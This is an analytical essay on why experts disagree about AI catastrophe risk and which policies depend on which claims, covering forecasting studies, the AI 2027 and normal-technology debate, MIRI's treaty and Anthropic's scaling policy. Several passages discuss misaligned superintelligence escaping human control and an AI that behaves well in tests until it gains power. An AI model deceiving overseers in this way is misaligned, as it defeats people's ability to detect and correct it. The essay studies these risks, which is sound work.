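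The broader set also combines misuse with misalignment, and the groups' views on these differ greatly. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a 17-fold difference. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to misuse causing a large drop in well-being. The similar totals of 40% and 30% therefore partly reflect different fears.

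### Premises from a podcast

An adversarial collaboration takes months and needs willing opponents. *Why They Disagree*, by the business-school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, instead uses what people have already said in public, in nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models first summarised what each guest said about AI's effects on people. They then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them, and sorted the premises into five types: facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to infer.

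For existential risk, the models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They classified 82% of these pairs as contradictory and searched for the premises responsible. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled. In the comparison of Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one root is a forecast about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is the causal question of whether many good AI systems could make one system's failure recoverable. Settling the first root would also resolve four other disagreements between them.

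Much of what the guests say is factual, so many of their disagreements might be factual for that reason alone. The study therefore compares the share of root disagreements that each type of premise accounts for with its share of all premises in the paired arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
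| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Disagreements about forecasts are more than twice as common as the baseline predicts, and disagreements about facts are half as common as it predicts. The pattern varies by subject. On jobs, forecasts account for nearly half of the roots. On AI companions, values and definitions seem to matter more than the baseline predicts, though that sample is too small to be sure.

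Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. They found nothing invented, and both fully accepted 196 of the chains. That is reassuring about the extraction, but models had also written the summaries. The study relies on how often the models agreed with one another to support the later steps, in which models decide what contradicts what and which disagreements are roots.

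Another limit is that the method can pair an optimist from 2018 with a pessimist from 2026, so some of the disagreements over forecasts may only reflect what each speaker had seen at the time. The percentages also count every disagreement equally, though one dispute about values could matter more to two people than five about causes. And the 40.1% share for causes doesn't show which causal claims divide people, since both takeoff and control involve causal claims.

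In the study's catalogue of arguments, the most common pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers used, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, which 10 speakers used, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Both could be true, because the first is about what a superintelligence would do and the second is about whether we are close to building one. A smaller group of optimists answers the pessimists directly by arguing that AI is designed rather than evolved and so lacks the drives that would make it dangerous.

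*Why They Disagree* cites the adversarial collaboration as independent support for its finding that the dispute isn't mainly moral. The sceptics' comments support this finding, since the sceptics didn't dismiss small risks. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But the collaboration also revealed a disagreement about how much to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the five types.

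### Normal technology and *AI 2027*

The best-known public dispute of this kind is between Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*.

| Claim | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project | Main kind of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is an incoherent idea | AI will far surpass the best people in nearly every field | Definition, then forecast |
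| Self-improvement | It won't cause a fast takeoff | A loop of AI improving AI will start within two to ten years | Cause |
| Diffusion | Large economic effects will take decades | Very capable AI will overcome most of the obstacles quickly | Cause |
| Control | People can control AI without first aligning it | People would lose control of a misaligned superintelligence | Cause |

The evidence from 2026 favours different sides on different claims. AI's mathematical results and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed fit the AI Futures Project's expectations better. The lack so far of any large effect on growth or employment fits Narayanan and Kapoor's. On control, Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents gave each side some evidence for its view.

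Some rows also matter more than others to each side's view of the danger. The AI Futures Project could accept that ordinary companies will take decades to adopt AI and still fear a system that has never left its developer's data centre. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor could concede much about capability and still argue that people will stay in charge. But if either side gave up its view of control, it would have to change its mind about the risk.

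The AI Futures Project thinks the real difference between experts is their whole picture of how AI will develop, not any single claim. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing the two accounts for a similar reason. This view has some merit, because all four rows depend partly on how far intelligence alone can overcome slow experiments, missing data, laws and human resistance. In the podcast study's terms, that question would be the root, and much of the other disagreement would follow from it.

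The adversarial collaboration found something similar. Its sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. The same event can therefore look like a harmless exception to the sceptics and an early warning to the concerned group.

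But people can disagree about the whole picture without differing in how they think generally. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, it may be engaging in special pleading. Another reader suggested that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to argue from theory, while those who expect the world to go on as before can cite history. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence that the argument is weak. This reply is a reason to be less confident in the concerned group's 20%, but it supports the sceptics' 0.12% much less, because those records come mostly from questions about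 the next year or two.

An overall view of AI's future also consists of separate claims, each of which can be wrong independently of the others. If AI fully automates AI research in 2029 and progress then barely speeds up, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about self-improvement, whether or not the rest of its account is right. People who defend a view only as a whole can always excuse such a failure by pointing to what they got right elsewhere.

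### How much could capability explain?

LEAP's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who accept both figures but disagree about how fast AI will progress can therefore differ at most fivefold in their overall estimates of the risk. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed about 170-fold, so even if disagreement about capability explained a fivefold difference, a gap of more than thirtyfold would remain unexplained.

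This comparison is partly unfair because LEAP defines catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is far less extreme than extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The collaboration's closest question was whether, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Capability could then account for a factor of five in this 32-fold gap, and something else would have to explain the remaining factor of 6.4. In percentage points, capability would account for 8 of the 31.

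LEAP surveyed a broad group of experts in 2026, while in 2023 the collaboration's organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed, which guaranteed a wide gap. LEAP's two scenarios also describe only 2030. People who agree about 2030 may still disagree about whether AI will be superintelligent by 2080, so disputes about capability could produce more than a fivefold difference.

The collaboration's own figures provide a check that doesn't depend on LEAP. Suppose that an existential catastrophe requires the powerful AI that both groups expected by 2100. Dividing each group's final estimate by its chance of such AI gives the risk if it arrives:

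Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 90% = 0.13%.

Concerned group: 20% ÷ 88% = 23%.

The gap is still about 170-fold. Whether AI will outperform people at most mental work this century therefore explains almost none of it.

The groups may still disagree about AI far beyond that level. If the sceptics thought such AI was as dangerous as the concerned group did, at 23%, they could reach their estimate of 0.12% only by giving it about a 0.5% chance of arriving before 2100. A sceptic could believe that and still give powerful AI a 90% chance, but only if they were almost certain that takeoff would be slow or never happen. In their written reasons, several sceptics also saw no good reason to expect AI to want people dead, and several thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard even for an AI that did.

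## Which claims does each AI policy depend on?

A sceptic who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and a safety researcher who puts it at 20% can both support a law that is worth having at either figure. A duty to report accidents caused by AI is probably such a law, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence may be worth having only at the higher figure.

Cost-benefit analysis gives a rough test. A policy is worth adopting if

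p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the harm without the policy, r is the share of that probability the policy removes, L is the size of the loss, and C is the policy's cost, including any new harm it does. Suppose a safety rule costs $100 million a year and would prevent one in ten accidents of a kind that does $50 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the chance of such an accident is above 2% a year, because $100 million is 2% of a tenth of $50 billion.

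Disputes about AI policy are mostly about p, but someone can oppose a policy despite a high p because it would remove little of the risk, or support one despite a tiny p because it has almost no downsides. The last column of the table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these quantities.

| Policy | What has to be true | How probable it has to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies report serious incidents | AI systems in use sometimes do harm | Already true |
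| Outside audits of developers | Developers can miss or understate a danger that an outsider would find | Low, since an audit costs little next to a frontier model |
| Testing before release | A new model may have dangerous abilities, and some warning would help defenders | Low for a short test, higher if testing delays the release for long |
| Support for displaced workers | AI can do many people's jobs, and employers use it to replace them | Very low for aid paid after a job loss, high for retraining people in advance |
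| Treaty against superintelligence | Superintelligence is possible within decades, people could lose control of it, and countries would obey the treaty | About a 1% chance of extinction, in the worked example below |
| Halt to frontier development in one country | The same dangers are close, and rivals won't quickly catch up | Much higher than for the treaty, because the halt gains little time |

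None of the six policies requires a fast takeoff, though a fast takeoff would make it riskier to wait before adopting them.

Reporting rules depend least on forecasts, but they can fail for other reasons. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies key limits in the European Union's reporting duty. It warns that cases like the May 2026 incident at the software repository RubyGems and the June breach of an Australian government health portal could go unreported unless regulators interpret the rules with their purpose in mind.

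An audit can reveal details that a company's public statements leave out. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators showed its progress speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of the same report and calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two.

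### The treaty and its 10%

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

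The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes 243 times that much computing power (3⁵).

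The case for accepting all this is that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance at around 10%, but most of the evidence they quote measures something else:

- In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task. The other 62% gave less than 10%.
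- Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic".
- Dario Amodei gave 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include misuse and disasters that most people survive.
- Sam Altman and Elon Musk called AI a threat to humanity's existence without giving a number. Altman's remark dates from February 2015, before OpenAI existed.

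The 10% chance of extinction becomes a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" in the conclusion. The case for the treaty depends on p, the chance that superintelligence will wipe people out if nobody signs, and none of the quoted figures gives that chance.

The argument for the proposal doesn't depend on the 10% figure being exact. Scher and colleagues point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also argue that a halt would reduce misuse, mass unemployment and the risk of war, so people who don't fear misalignment might support it too.

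A worked example shows how much the number matters. Suppose the treaty would remove a quarter of the risk of extinction, since it might collapse, or researchers might fail to solve alignment in the time it gained. For the cost, LEAP's median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.15 million fewer people in 2050 if AI progress was rapid than if it was slow. If the treaty cost that many lives a year for 20 years, the total would be 23 million. With eight billion people alive, the treaty breaks even when p is

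23 million ÷ (25% × 8 billion) = 1.15%.

If the risk is 10%, the treaty would save 200 million lives on average, nearly nine times its cost. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, it would save 2.4 million, about a tenth of its cost. Counting the other benefits of better AI would raise the break-even risk, and counting future generations would lower it a lot. Enforcement could also do harm, because Scher and colleagues would let countries go beyond sanctions to disrupt a rogue project. A 1% chance that this led to a war killing a billion people would add 10 million expected deaths and raise the break-even risk to 1.65%.

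The case for the treaty would still hold if the real figure were 5%, but on these assumptions it would fail at 0.1%. Quotations from Altman and Musk don't help to choose between those figures.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until AI starts to look dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive rules. More chips will also have spread around the world by then. This argument is more persuasive if takeoff is likely to be fast.

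A halt by the United States alone would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so even someone who puts the risk at 20% could reasonably oppose such a halt.

### If AI turns out to be normal

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the treaty even if it didn't sacrifice any medical advances. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. Restricting access makes AI easier to monitor, which matters if superintelligence is coming. But if AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people and companies using it for their own ends, and concentrating control of it makes those dangers worse. When thousands of applications rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers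 running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that compromise can't solve this problem. For example, releasing models for anyone to download would increase competition and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but might release something uncontrollable if it isn't. The paper also rejects calculations like the one above, because we have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model from which to derive p. And it argues that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

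Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. Waiting was safe in that case because the astronomers had seven years and knew that better measurements would come long before any impact. Narayanan and Kapoor expect evidence about AI to come early enough too, because a system that misreads its instructions would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and they think better AI will help people detect it.

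In response to the argument about concentration, Scher and colleagues say that without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. The treaty would at least prevent that. The danger of everyone relying on one flawed model is also a stronger objection to licensing a few companies to continue than to stopping them all. But the treaty would give governments broad powers to track chips and researchers, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers.

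They also doubt that better defences would be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be harder to defend against than to attack with. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Most of their proposals meet this standard, including early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They acknowledge that their support for open models does not, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, though, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

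Other people argue for acting on a possibility without accepting a treaty. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal, assumes without trying to justify it that there is a "real possibility" that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It recommends that governments start building the institutions they would need now, because this takes years. If that change didn't happen, a government would have hired some experts it didn't need. C is small here, so a small p is enough to justify building the institutions, but the same p wouldn't automatically justify a ban.

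The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with the normal-technology view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers are unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the labour market and the dangers need different arguments. An employer has to reorganise its work before AI can replace its staff, but an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against misuse. That risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

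In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has happened, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. They ask anyone who wants stronger interventions to say where the limit is, and whether it would allow a ban on open models or restrictions on where researchers can travel.

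Their historical warning is the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. It opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case shows well how much harm a precaution can do. It shows less about how much harm one might prevent, since few people thought encryption could end civilisation.

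### A threshold for speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has separate thresholds for AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, AI that could sabotage important work if it were misaligned, and AI that automates research. The company can therefore conclude that its research has sped up without concluding that its models are misaligned.

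There are two ways to meet the research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which has several conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
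2. Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic clarified this part of the policy in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that researchers might need to become about ten times as productive to double the rate of progress, so the two readings would set very different thresholds.

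On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in documents for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

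The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. An acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it has happened. But the policy doesn't specify how confident the company has to be, or how soon the doubling has to come. A manager who is 90% sure of a doubling within three months and one who is 55% sure of a doubling within two years could both say they expect it. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing them.

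Whether that is precise enough depends on what the threshold triggers. Anthropic plans to record all critical work on its AI and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of alignment, and reports reviewed by an outside expert. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the commitment at this threshold is to pursue goals in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic describes those goals as public targets, not hard commitments. These measures would be worth having even if the expected doubling never came, so a vague expectation is good enough for them, though it would not be for a threshold that halted the company's research.

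The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models don't have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe acting on their own. Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace of development. Somebody could reject this claim about competitors while agreeing with everything Anthropic says about speed.

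### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

People who campaign against biased or unreliable AI often complain that warnings of extinction distract from harm already happening. If they are right, treaties and incident reporting compete for support even though a government could adopt both.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. According to the University of Zurich, where they work, participants in the United States and Britain read headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or described AI's benefits.

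Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms to begin with. The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. Hoes also doesn't seem to have been hoping for this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that she announced it in a post where she called the extinction story "sci-fi doom".

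This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias. But a person answering a survey can worry about both, while a legislative committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between the two subjects. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. Fear of extinction could even increase legislators' attention to present harms, if it persuaded them to set up a committee that then spent most of its time on those harms.

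To find out, a researcher could start with the AI bills that American state legislatures considered in 2024, which numbered about 700 according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The researcher could sort them by the harm they addressed and compare states where extinction warnings got more attention with states where they got less. But those states may also differ in other ways. Better evidence would come from giving randomly chosen legislative staff a briefing on either subject and then tracking which bills they worked on.

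Extinction warnings can also fail even if they don't distract anyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and concluded that people respond more to nearby harms, such as job loss or damage to their mental health. They think people avoid dwelling on death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Warnings can create opponents too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that California's AI safety bill united its critics in 2024, partly because its justification didn't convince people who rejected its unstated premises.

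### What opponents have endorsed together

In July 2025 several people from both sides of the dispute over *AI 2027* attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint article in the magazine Asterisk that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), which lists eleven points of agreement.

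Both sides support several of the same policies. They think governments should require the developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should examine models during training and again at the end. They want better legal protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers, and more government staff who understand the technology. They agree that nobody should let today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also want methods of controlling AI that would work even if it was misaligned.

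Kokotajlo and his colleagues support some of the same policies as Narayanan and Kapoor, but for different reasons. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect control to fail once AI is far beyond human ability, so they see it mainly as a way to protect people while researchers work on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to keep working. Both sides think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, information about new abilities and safety incidents would still help regulators.

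Kapoor and colleagues also agreed that AI probably wouldn't be making scientific discoveries independently by early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that shared forecast was wrong, because AI was already making such discoveries in 2026. But none of the policies depends on the forecast, and faster progress makes audits and disclosure more urgent.

The joint article doesn't settle how far these measures should go. An auditor who finds a dangerous model might have the power to block its release, or only to publish a report. People who agree that models should be audited will probably disagree about which power auditors should have, because blocking a release has much greater downsides and so requires more confidence that the danger is real.

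Scher and colleagues would go much further than either side of the joint article but would start in a similar place. They accept that governments aren't yet willing to sign their treaty, so they propose to reach it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust between countries. Governments could take those first steps without agreeing on whether the treaty will ever be necessary.
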